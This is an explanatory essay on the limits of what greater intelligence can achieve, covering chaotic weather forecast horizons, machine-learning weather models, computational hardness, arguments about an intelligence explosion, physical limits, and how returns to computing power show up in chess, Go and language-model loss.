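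A clever agent can still help here by working out which measurement would be most informative, or by finding a pattern in what others take for noise. For example, the digits from a pseudo-random number generator look like chance, but anyone who works out the rule and the starting number can predict them all. The error of the best existing predictor is therefore only an upper bound on the irreducible error. Likewise, we cannot tell from the best political forecasters' errors alone how many were avoidable.

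### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In weather forecasting, missing information can matter more and more with time. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975) pointed out that observations may fit several different states of the atmosphere, and that if forecasters cannot tell from them which state is the true one, they have no basis for saying which of the later states will follow.

In a chaotic system, small differences between two states grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ and it grows at rate λ, the error after time *t* is

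δ(*t*) = δ · e^(λ*t*)

Suppose a forecast stops being useful when its error reaches Δ. Setting δ · e^(λ*T*) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the forecast horizon:

*T* = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, their growth rate λ is about 0.35 per day. Halving the initial error δ then adds two days to the forecast horizon, and cutting it a thousandfold adds about twenty, since that is roughly ten halvings. Extending the horizon by a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as precise. A more intelligent forecaster can reduce δ by getting more out of the same observations, and can correct mistakes in the forecasting model that add to the error as the forecast runs, but it can't change λ, which is a property of the atmosphere.

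In principle, the formula allows any forecast horizon if the initial measurement is precise enough. In *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) explain why this is little use in turbulent air. The formula holds only while the error is smaller than the smallest motions in the flow, and those motions are extremely fast. For a wind of ten metres a second, with turbulence that arises over a kilometre, their estimates imply that the tiniest errors double in about two thousandths of a second, and that the formula stops holding once the error reaches about six centimetres a second. To keep the error below that threshold for one second, a forecaster would need an initial error about 10¹³⁷ times smaller than the threshold.

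The weather has no single λ, because larger errors grow more slowly than smaller ones. Weather forecasts deal only with the larger errors. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) contrasts an error doubling time of about five days in early models of the large-scale circulation with one of a few minutes for structures the size of thunderstorms.

### Lorenz's finite horizon

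In 1969 Lorenz used this difference between scales to argue for a much stricter limit. He proposed that in some fluids, two states that differ by a small error will, within a finite time, become as different as two states picked at random, and that this time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Physics Today's *the real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* points out that Lorenz's famous 1963 paper on chaos could not have shown this, because its equations do not describe how flows at different scales interact.

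The argument follows an error as it spreads upwards. An error in a small eddy soon disturbs eddies twice as large, which disturb eddies twice as large again, until the error reaches the weather systems on a forecast map. Observing eddies half the size of the smallest ones observed before delays the error by one extra step. But small eddies turn over faster than large ones, so each extra step is shorter than the last. In the standard theory of turbulence, halving an eddy's size multiplies its turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the last and longest step takes time *T*₁, the total cannot exceed

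*T*₁ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + ...) ≈ 2.7 × *T*₁

*Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* uses this scaling to show that the horizon stays finite no matter how small the scales forecasters observe. If, for example, the last step takes five days, observing everything down to 1/32 of the largest size gives a horizon of 12.2 days, and going down to 1/1,024 gives 13.4 days. Observing every smaller eddy perfectly would add about three hours.

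The argument depends on how fast errors grow at small scales. If every step took equally long, the sum would have no limit and better measurements would always allow longer forecasts. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that its equation describes two-dimensional flow, while he emphasised results for a different kind of turbulence. Other critics object that the model leaves out processes that matter in the real atmosphere, a criticism Lorenz later acknowledged.

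The familiar limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts was extrapolated from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) lists estimates from 7 to 15 days, and some recent simulations with detailed physics reach 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. The two-week limit is an estimate from models, so better models could change it.

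### What have AI weather models shown?

Machine-learning weather models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed weather records instead of solving the equations of physics. They now beat the best physics-based models on many measures, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Researchers had once estimated that forecasting from past data would take about 10³⁰ years of records, but that requirement came largely from the method they assumed, which was to search the records for a day that closely resembles today. Neural networks instead learn a general rule for how one state of the weather leads to the next, and they need far less data.

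Vonich and Hakim (2025) made the most direct challenge to the two-week horizon in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They ran GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, from 732 starting times in 2020. After each run they compared the forecast with what had happened, calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error, and ran the model again. These adjustments cut the ten-day error by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of runs with greater numerical precision, the adjusted forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days.

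No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the weather that came later. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that such starting states exist, and the adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in weather measurements. But the adjustments seem to have done more than correct the record of the atmosphere, because four days ahead they cut GraphCast's error by 62% and that of Pangu-Weather, another machine-learning model, by only 21%.

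In November 2026, Vonich and Hakim published *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, which tested the alternative explanation that their earlier adjustments to the starting state had compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. They left the starting state alone and adjusted the model instead, fitting it separately to each of 36 stretches of weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state. Tuning just 1,536 numbers, about 0.004% of the model's total, cut the error on the tenth day by 71%. A close fit to weather that has already happened is therefore weak evidence about what went wrong in the original forecast.

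They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The accepted changes reduced the ten-day error by 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather, compared with 79% and 14% without this requirement. Better knowledge of the starting state therefore probably accounts for some of the original gain, but much less than the first study suggested. Vonich and Hakim now say that the new results cast doubt on their earlier interpretation of 30-day skill as evidence for a longer natural limit.

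Another reason for doubt is that machine-learning models do not reproduce the explosive early growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz's argument rests. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace this to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They ran four versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, tiny errors grew much more like they do in physics-based models, and forecasts were useful for only two days.

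Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern in a simple mathematical system whose true behavior they knew exactly. Networks given every scale of motion behaved more like the real system, but their forecast errors were about seven times as large as those of networks given only the large, slow motions. The researchers argue that the networks without the small motions learn their average effect but not their rapid error growth. For the two-week limit, this means that slow error growth in GraphCast does not show that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim suggested in 2025 that small-scale errors might affect large weather systems only weakly, but a model that leaves out the small scales cannot be used to test that.

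Models that produce a range of possible forecasts seem to share the defect. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined four of them and concluded that they poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale differences. The clearest evidence comes from one model, NeuralGCM. In the other three, the small-scale differences were so large at the start that they had little room to grow. The test also covered only one starting date.

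Forecasters have made firmer progress beyond two weeks by asking easier questions, such as whether a region will probably have an unusually cold week, which can be answered without knowing the position of every storm. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It matched the leading physics-based system, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), overall and beat it on several measures five to six weeks ahead. In *AIFS-SUBS*, ECMWF researchers Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) report that their machine-learning model matches the physics-based one from the second week to the sixth. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a machine-learning forecast from 20 November 2025 that predicted a severe cold spell in the eastern United States in mid-December, which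 ECMWF's model missed. One success is weak evidence, but results over several years also show gains.

These forecasts draw on slower processes that can be predicted further ahead, so they do not break Lorenz's limit, which concerns the detailed state of the atmosphere. A more intelligent forecaster may therefore gain more by finding what remains predictable than by extending a detailed forecast by a few days.

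### Problems that take too much computation

A problem can be hard even when no information is missing. Computer scientists describe this kind of difficulty by how fast the computation needed to solve a problem grows with its size, *n*. The table shows the effect of more computing power.

| Cost grows as | With 1,000 times the computing power | With 1,000,000 times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
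| *n* | 1,000 times the size | 1,000,000 times the size |
| *n*² | 32 times the size | 1,000 times the size |
| *n*³ | 10 times the size | 100 times the size |
| 2ⁿ | 10 units larger | 20 units larger |

When the computing power a problem needs grows as 2ⁿ, someone who can handle a problem of size 50 needs about a thousand times as much to reach 60, and about 10¹⁵ times as much to reach 100. The code-breaker in Walsh's argument got the same logarithmic return, gaining one digit from each doubling of computers.

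Planning a delivery route is a well-known example. It is a version of the travelling salesman problem, on which Kauffman and Levin tested their rule. With 61 cities, there are about 4 × 10⁸¹ possible round trips. The problem belongs to a large family, called NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case, and most researchers believe none exists.

A delivery company can manage with a route that is close to the shortest. If its route is within 2% of the optimum, even a superintelligence with unlimited computing power could shorten it by at most about 2%. Mathematicians can check how close a route is without finding the optimum, by calculating a length that no route can beat and comparing the route with that. By 2007, they had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the optimum. On a journey of 10,000 km, that would leave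 less than 5 km to save.

Computational hardness therefore does not stop an AI from planning excellent routes, but people with ordinary computers can plan them too, so a superintelligent AI has little left to gain. Closing the remaining gap to the best possible route may take an astronomical amount of computing and be worth almost nothing. For some other hard problems, computer scientists have proved that finding even a rough approximation is as hard as finding the exact answer. The best feasible solution to these problems may be far worse than the optimum, so a better method could be worth a lot.

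Better methods matter more than the table suggests, because each row assumes a fixed algorithm. In route planning, researchers have found the provably shortest route through 85,900 places, which no conceivable computer could have done by trying every route. They succeeded because people found clever ways to rule out most routes without examining them. This is a counterexample to a claim that Yampolskiy (2017) repeats from his earlier work in *The Singularity May Be Near*: if the usual assumptions about hard problems are right, better solutions to them will come from more hardware, not greater intelligence.

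Some of the assumptions may also be wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that, for a basic kind of logic puzzle, every algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI produced candidate refutations of it in 2026. A refutation could considerably change the returns to computing power, though it would not make hard problems easy. For instance, if running time grew as 2^√*n* instead of 2ⁿ, a thousandfold increase in computing power would raise the largest solvable problem from size 100 to size 400.

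### Naam's argument from chemistry

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam used computational hardness to argue against an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, beginning with chemistry. Researchers have simulated molecules on computers since the 1950s, and the work is still hard even though a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did then. Chemists can't exactly solve the Schrödinger equation, which governs atoms and molecules, for more than a few electrons. They use approximations instead, but even the fastest and least accurate of these need computing time that grows with the square of the problem's size.

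Naam then supposes that designing intelligence is also an *n*² problem, so that a mind twice as intelligent takes four times the work to design. A human team at level 1 builds an AI at level 2. The AI can do twice as much work as the team, but twice the work yields only √2 times the intelligence, so its successor reaches 2.83, a gain of about 40%. The next gain is 19%, and later ones keep shrinking. Together the gains multiply to 2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 2, so the successors can at most double the first AI's intelligence, to level 4.

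That ceiling depends on the calculation's assumption that each generation has the same amount of time and starts from scratch. Suppose instead that each AI builds on the work already done, as engineers normally do, and upgrades itself continuously. With the same *n*² difficulty, its level would rise by 2 in every period, from 2 to 4, then 6, then 8, with no ceiling. Naam would still be right that there is no explosion, because each doubling would take twice as long as the one before.

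Naam's other example fits neither calculation. He notes that Intel used tens of thousands of people and its own processors to design better processors, without any sudden takeoff. But he also says that each doubling took roughly the same time. That is exponential growth, much faster than his *n*² model allows, although the effort put into chips also grew.

### Gwern's replies

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen disputes nearly every step of the argument that computational complexity limits AI. The steps are that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard, that the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than others, that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards, and that those rewards have little long-term effect.

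Gwern's most important reply is that the theorems usually concern the worst case, whereas real problems are often much easier. Programmers commonly sort lists with Quicksort, even though its worst-case running time grows as *n*², because it is usually faster than algorithms with better guarantees. Engineers routinely use programs that solve enormous logic puzzles of a type that is intractable in theory. An agent can also settle for an approximation, use a method that occasionally fails, or exploit something special about the cases it meets.

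Protein folding is a good example from Naam's own field. He listed it among the problems that remained hard despite decades of faster computers. AlphaFold later predicted most protein structures well by learning from structures that biologists had already measured, without simulating the motion of every atom. Exact simulation still takes as much computation as ever, but for many purposes biologists no longer need it.

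Agents can also change the problem so that they no longer need to solve the original one, which remains just as hard. A driverless car that sees less well than a person can carry a laser scanner, and a warehouse robot that gets lost easily can follow barcodes on the floor.

Gwern adds that theorists deliberately ignore constant factors, such as how fast a machine carries out each step. Two agents can face the same growth in running time while one is a thousand times faster. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, similarly says that robots trying to defeat humanity would not have to solve every hard problem quickly, because "they'd merely need to be smarter than us". This argument is strong when running time grows as *n*² or *n*³, but weak when it really grows as 2ⁿ, because an agent that is a thousand times faster can then handle problems only ten units larger. Gwern argues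 that small advantages can bring large rewards, so even those ten units could matter.

An early version of Naam's post claimed that an AI could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern answered that the AI could reach 100% by copying itself. Gwern also objects that Naam's model assumes a fixed supply of computing power, because an AI may be able to acquire more computers.

These replies show that a problem's complexity class is a very poor guide to how far one agent can outperform another, but they do not show that the gap will be large. Estimating the gap for a particular task requires knowing how good the present approximations are and how much a better one would be worth.

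### Real time and physical limits

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would constrain even a superintelligence. The first two columns of the table below follow their list, and the last column lists ways to ease each limit.

| Limit | What it covers | What could ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and maximum rates of computation and densities of information | Nothing, though today's machines are far from most of these limits |
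| Real time | Experiments on organisms, economies and other systems that nobody can simulate precisely enough | Better simulations, parallel trials, and fewer but better-chosen experiments |
| Physical manipulation | The time, energy and materials that building takes, and arrangements of matter that are impossible | More machines and better production methods |
| Ignorance and limited control | Incomplete knowledge and measurements of finite precision | Better sensors and more frequent correction |
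| Computational complexity | Problems whose worst cases take too much computation | Approximations, better algorithms and more computers |
| Logic | Questions that no general procedure can answer, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop | Nothing in general, though many particular cases have answers |

Some physical limits are far beyond current technology. At room temperature, the minimum energy for erasing a bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-watt device could in principle erase more than 10²⁰ bits a second. The speed of light matters sooner for an AI that has to coordinate computers around the world. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach the opposite side of the Earth, which is a long delay for a processor that carries out billions of operations a second.

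In practice, waiting is more likely to hold up an AI's work. Suppose a research project takes ten years, with four spent on thinking and six on experiments that have to run one after another. An AI that thought infinitely fast would still need six years, so it would finish only 1.67 times as fast. Greater intelligence may not shorten each experiment, but it can reduce the number needed. If the six years consist of six one-year experiments and better reasoning makes four of them unnecessary, the AI would finish in two years, which is five times as fast as the original project.

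The list comes with the caveat that its limits do not easily show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or return the climate to its pre-industrial state. None of these feats obviously requires a signal faster than light or an exact solution to an NP-hard problem. Ruling one out would require showing that every way of achieving it runs into a limit, which a general list cannot do.

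### Prediction and control

An agent that cannot predict a system may still be able to control it. Nobody can predict which way a broomstick balanced on a fingertip will lean in ten seconds, but with practice a person can keep it upright for minutes by watching it and moving their hand. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly hoped to control the weather in a similar way. Gwern cites the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of him: "All processes that are unstable we shall control."

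A simple calculation shows why this can work in a chaotic system. Suppose again that errors double every two days, and that a controller can measure a system's deviation from its target to within one unit and push it back by the measured amount. Each correction leaves a deviation of at most one unit, which then grows until the next correction. It reaches about 1.4 units with daily corrections, 11 with weekly corrections, and 1,000 with corrections every twenty days. The deviation stays within these limits for as long as the corrections continue, whereas the error in a single forecast keeps growing exponentially.

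Control without foresight requires observing the system often enough, acting before a deviation becomes too large, and having the strength to correct it. The weather is still uncontrolled largely because nobody can measure and move enough air in enough places. An AI's advantage would therefore depend less on long-range prediction and more on fast reactions, many sensors and wide access to machinery. An AI leader could run a company or a country without seeing far ahead, but human leaders also adjust their plans, so the AI would do better only to the extent that it noticed problems sooner or corrected them better.

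Some decisions cannot be corrected later. A spacecraft that has used up its fuel cannot change course, and a government that starts a war may be unable to stop it. In such cases the outcome depends on what the agent could foresee when it acted, and later adjustments cannot compensate for the limits on prediction.

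## What do chess, Go and language models show about returns to computing power?

Chess and Go involve no chance and no hidden information, so nearly all the difficulty of playing them well is computational. Both games also have long records of how strong programs were and how much computing power they used.

### The chess record

In a January 2018 post for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten showed the Elo ratings of chess programs since the 1980s. Elo measures playing strength on a scale where the same difference in points always means the same expected score, so a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%. For more than 30 years the ratings rose in almost a straight line, while computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially.

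When performance rises in a straight line while an input grows exponentially, the return is logarithmic, so multiplying the input by a given factor always adds the same number of points. The way chess programs search helps explain this. If each side had ten possible moves in every position, a program would have to examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, and a million to look six moves ahead. Looking one move further ahead would therefore take ten times the computing power.

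Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) estimated the size of the return in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They studied chess programs from 1957 to 2019, using games against people up to 2006 and World Computer Chess Championship results after that. On average, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or 73 per doubling. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had assumed a similar 200 points per tenfold increase when they planned its hardware.

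At 242 rating points per tenfold increase in speed, a chess program that goes from one million positions a second to two million gains 73 points. The same extra million would add only half a point to Deep Blue, which examined 200 million a second. The marginal return had fallen by a factor of about 140, but programs still improved by an average of 38 points a year. In 1967, MacHack drew one game and lost four in its first tournament. By 2021, the best engine, Stockfish, had a rating of 3,547, which was 665 points above Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, the highest rating any human has reached. This gap is approximate because people and engines rarely play each other in rated games.

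The figure of 242 points probably overstates the effect of hardware. Thompson and colleagues found that differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings, but algorithms were improving over the same decades, so comparing ratings with computing power alone attributes the gains from both to hardware. They cite a test in which a modern chess program played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer. If algorithms improved about as fast as hardware, as Felten suggested, then a tenfold increase in effective compute added only about 120 points.

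Felten used the chess record to question the idea of an intelligence explosion. Suppose designing better machines is like chess, so that a machine's rate of improvement depends only on the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence after time *T* would then be roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, which grows only slightly faster than linearly. He found this plausible but said nobody could be sure, and he argued that people who predict an explosion have to explain why machine design would differ from chess.

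The chess engines did not design their successors, so they cannot settle the question. The straight line also depends partly on the scale, the same ambiguity as with Walsh's code-breaker. Elo is logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies the expected ratio of points won to points lost by ten. By that ratio, chess programs have improved exponentially, and a program with ten times the computing power does about four times as well against an opponent of fixed strength.

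### Go

Progress in Go came later than in chess but was then faster. Zobrist's 1970 dissertation started the field, but as late as 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might take a century for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2006, a new search method brought programs to the level of an advanced amateur, though only on a small 9×9 board. Ten years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one on the full board. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue.

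In Go, each tenfold increase in computing power added an estimated 246 rating points on average, almost the same as in chess. But computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation in strength, which leaves much more room than in chess for better methods. AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, had a rating of 5,135, about 1,300 points above the human champion Shin Jinseo. At the average rate, a lead that large would take about 270,000 times as much computing power. DeepMind's hardware did not grow nearly that much in the year after Lee Sedol's defeat, so most of the gain must have come from the way the program learned.

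AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Yudkowsky has repeated from memory an estimate by Gwern that a program of this kind was level with human players for only about 30 minutes of a three-day training run. The estimate is rough, but it illustrates why logarithmic returns alone don't imply a long stay near human level. Going from good amateur to champion may take many doublings of effort, but a machine can get through those doublings within hours.

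### How far away is perfect play?

Nobody has solved chess or Go, so nobody knows what rating a perfect player would have, though draws offer a clue in chess. The best engines now draw nearly all their games against one another from the normal starting position, so organisers of engine tournaments often impose lopsided openings to get decisive results. We would expect this many draws if chess is a draw with perfect play and the engines seldom make a mistake serious enough to lose.

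Suppose an engine would draw 99 out of 100 games against a perfect opponent and lose the other one. The perfect player would score 50.5%, a lead of less than four Elo points. If the engine lost ten games and drew the rest, the lead would still be only 35 points. Engines could therefore be very close to the ceiling in head-to-head results, although they might still choose inferior moves in many positions without losing the game.

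Draws between chess engines are weaker evidence of near-perfect play than draws against a perfect player would be, because two engines may share a weakness and fail to exploit each other's mistakes. Go has no draws under its usual rules, which give the second player a bonus that includes half a point, so a program that is only slightly better can keep turning its advantage into wins. Chess and Go have had almost the same return to computing power, but this doesn't show whether their ceilings are equally far away.

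### Weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues also looked at three tasks with direct economic value: forecasting temperature, predicting how proteins fold, and finding oil. The table shows how much performance improved, on average, with each tenfold increase in computing power.

| Task | Improvement per tenfold increase | Data points | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
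| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Temperature three days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33 °F | 22 | 94% |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 5 | 87% |
| Offshore oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 | 85% |

Gaining 100 Elo points in chess or Go required multiplying computing power by about 2.6, while making temperature forecasts one degree more accurate required multiplying it by about a thousand.

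The weather record is the most convincing of the three. The error in the US weather agency's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. This took so much computing partly because halving the length, width and height of the blocks into which a model divides the atmosphere leaves eight times as many blocks to calculate. The error can't keep falling by the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing power, because nine more such increases would bring it to zero, which chaos and imperfect measurements make impossible.

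A power law, in which each tenfold increase removes about 8% of the error, fits the same weather data almost as well. Thompson and colleagues present their results as evidence of logarithmic returns rather than the power laws that economists usually assume, but the record is too short to distinguish the two, and returns diminish steeply under both.

The other two estimates are much weaker. For proteins, Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers but found usable figures on computing power for only five systems, which included two versions of AlphaFold and used different methods. For oil, they had planned to study four companies but had adequate data only for BP. Their estimate of 43 percentage points assumes that drilling became harder by 14 points a year as the easy sites ran out. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. Taken literally, the estimate means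 that better computers added some 228 percentage points to a success rate that cannot exceed 100%, and that harder drilling cancelled the gain. When two opposing trends are that large, a small error in estimating one produces a large error in the other.

### Do language models gain IQ points from computing power?

For language models, the best-studied output is the ability to predict text, which a model learns in pretraining, the first stage of its training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to the fourth. They do this for a large amount of text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. The average is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Loss falls roughly as a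 power law in computing power, with the shrinking gains already described.

Some researchers and commentators argue that what a model can do improves with the logarithm of effective compute. Their evidence comes partly from benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. As models improve, their success rate on a benchmark usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off as it nears 100%. On a logarithmic scale of effective compute, the curve is roughly symmetrical, and going from 10% to 90% takes about a tenfold increase in effective compute.

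A LessWrong estimate uses these curves to translate computing power into IQ. On some IQ tests, the chance of answering a question correctly also follows an S-shaped curve as the test-taker's IQ rises. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 50 IQ points on average. If the two curves describe the same thing, 50 IQ points correspond to one tenfold increase in effective compute. Nearly everyone has an IQ between 55 and 145, so the human range would span 1.8 tenfold increases. Going from the average IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18.

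The estimate depends on that condition, which may not hold, because a benchmark contains questions of varying difficulty and its curve need not be as wide as the curve for a single IQ question. The calculation also assumes an AI with a human-like mix of strengths and weaknesses, which no current model has. Its suggested margin of error runs from 25 to 100 IQ points per tenfold increase in effective compute, which would put the human range anywhere between an eightfold and a 4,000-fold difference in effective compute.

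Actual test scores suggest an even wider range. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project gives models IQ questions that are meant to be absent from their training data. The best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in mid-2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the human range would span 4.5 to 6 tenfold increases rather than two. The LessWrong estimate treats these scores as a lower bound on progress, because uneven abilities lower a model's total score, but the discrepancy shows that the exchange rate is based on little evidence.

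A reader also objected that the S-shaped curves reflect test design more than intelligence. Designers rarely publish a test that models already pass, and they choose its difficulty so that models won't pass it too soon. Scores on any fixed test have to flatten near 100%, however fast AI is improving. Extending the IQ scale upwards is even harder to justify, because there is little data on scores above about 145. An "IQ of 1,000" extrapolates from differences between people, and no test could measure it.

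### How fast is the input growing?

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the input to AI has grown tenfold a year, counting hardware, investment and algorithms together. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reported in its list of findings, *Our latest work*, that spending on computing was rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

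According to three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every six to eight months. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower progress when they retrained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved by a factor of about 44 in six years, or about 1.9 a year. Larger models may have gained more, so this result doesn't refute the higher estimates, but it suggests that the progress attributed to better algorithms comes largely from better data.

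Prices reflect the combined effect of many of these improvements. In *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In a summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) put this at four times the pace of DNA sequencing and six times that of computing power. Their example is a 75% score on a PhD-level science test. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model reached that score at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. That 725-fold fall is much faster than the overall trend, since 13-fold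 a year comes to only about 47-fold over 18 months.

We can't infer the cost of reaching a new level of performance from the falling cost of an old one. A new score might take ten times as much computing as the last, even while the price of every earlier score is falling fast. Buyers may not see the full saving either. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compiled more than 21,000 posted prices for AI services and found that prices adjusted for quality roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026, a steep fall but far less than 13-fold. The price per completed task stopped falling, because the amount of text used by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, grew faster than the price of text fell. Roodman followed the cheapest model at a fixed score, while Zhu followed the whole market, including buyers who moved to more demanding models. Zhu's index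 is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks used to measure quality.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that progress in predicting data underlies most other advances in AI and that companies should use it as a shared measure when they set safety standards. Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of these figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It covered 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

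In terms of Raschka's example, when loss falls by 0.022, the typical probability a model assigns to the correct next piece of text rises by about 2%, and when loss falls by 0.156, it rises by about 17%. At these rates, loss fell further in the nine months after February than in the three years before.

The factor is uncertain. METR puts it between four and ten, depending on the method used to fit the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces during the period.

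*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, offers a fairly ordinary explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. If so, the earlier flat stretch would have understated the returns and the later plunge would overstate them. Raschka wished for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether each unit of computing power began to produce larger gains or OpenAI began to use much more of it.

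Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes models capable. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

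Capability gains and the fall in loss accelerated at different times. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three out of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which had arrived while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. When loss began to fall quickly in 2026, two broad capability indexes showed no matching break in trend, according to Techkoll. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use long answers, an ability that raises test scores without changing loss. For now, the sevenfold acceleration in the fall in loss is not evidence that capability gains accelerated by the same factor.

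### Returns per unit and progress per year

If performance rises by *a* points with each tenfold increase in an input *C*, and *C* grows by a factor of *g* each year, then

return on one more unit of input = *a* / (*C* · ln 10)

progress per year = *a* · log₁₀ *g*

Adding a fixed amount of computing power yields a smaller gain as *C* grows, but the gain from multiplying it by a fixed factor does not depend on *C*, so progress stays steady as long as computing power grows by the same percentage each year. In chess, *a* was 242 and computing power grew by 38% a year, which gives 34 points a year, close to the 38 points a year that programs actually gained. If computing power had grown by only 10% a year, the same curve would have given ten points a year.

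Progress can therefore be fast in a given year even while returns to computing power are diminishing, so neither is good evidence against the other. Thompson and colleagues worried about the slowing improvement of computer chips because, once computing stops getting cheaper, each equal step in performance multiplies the cost.

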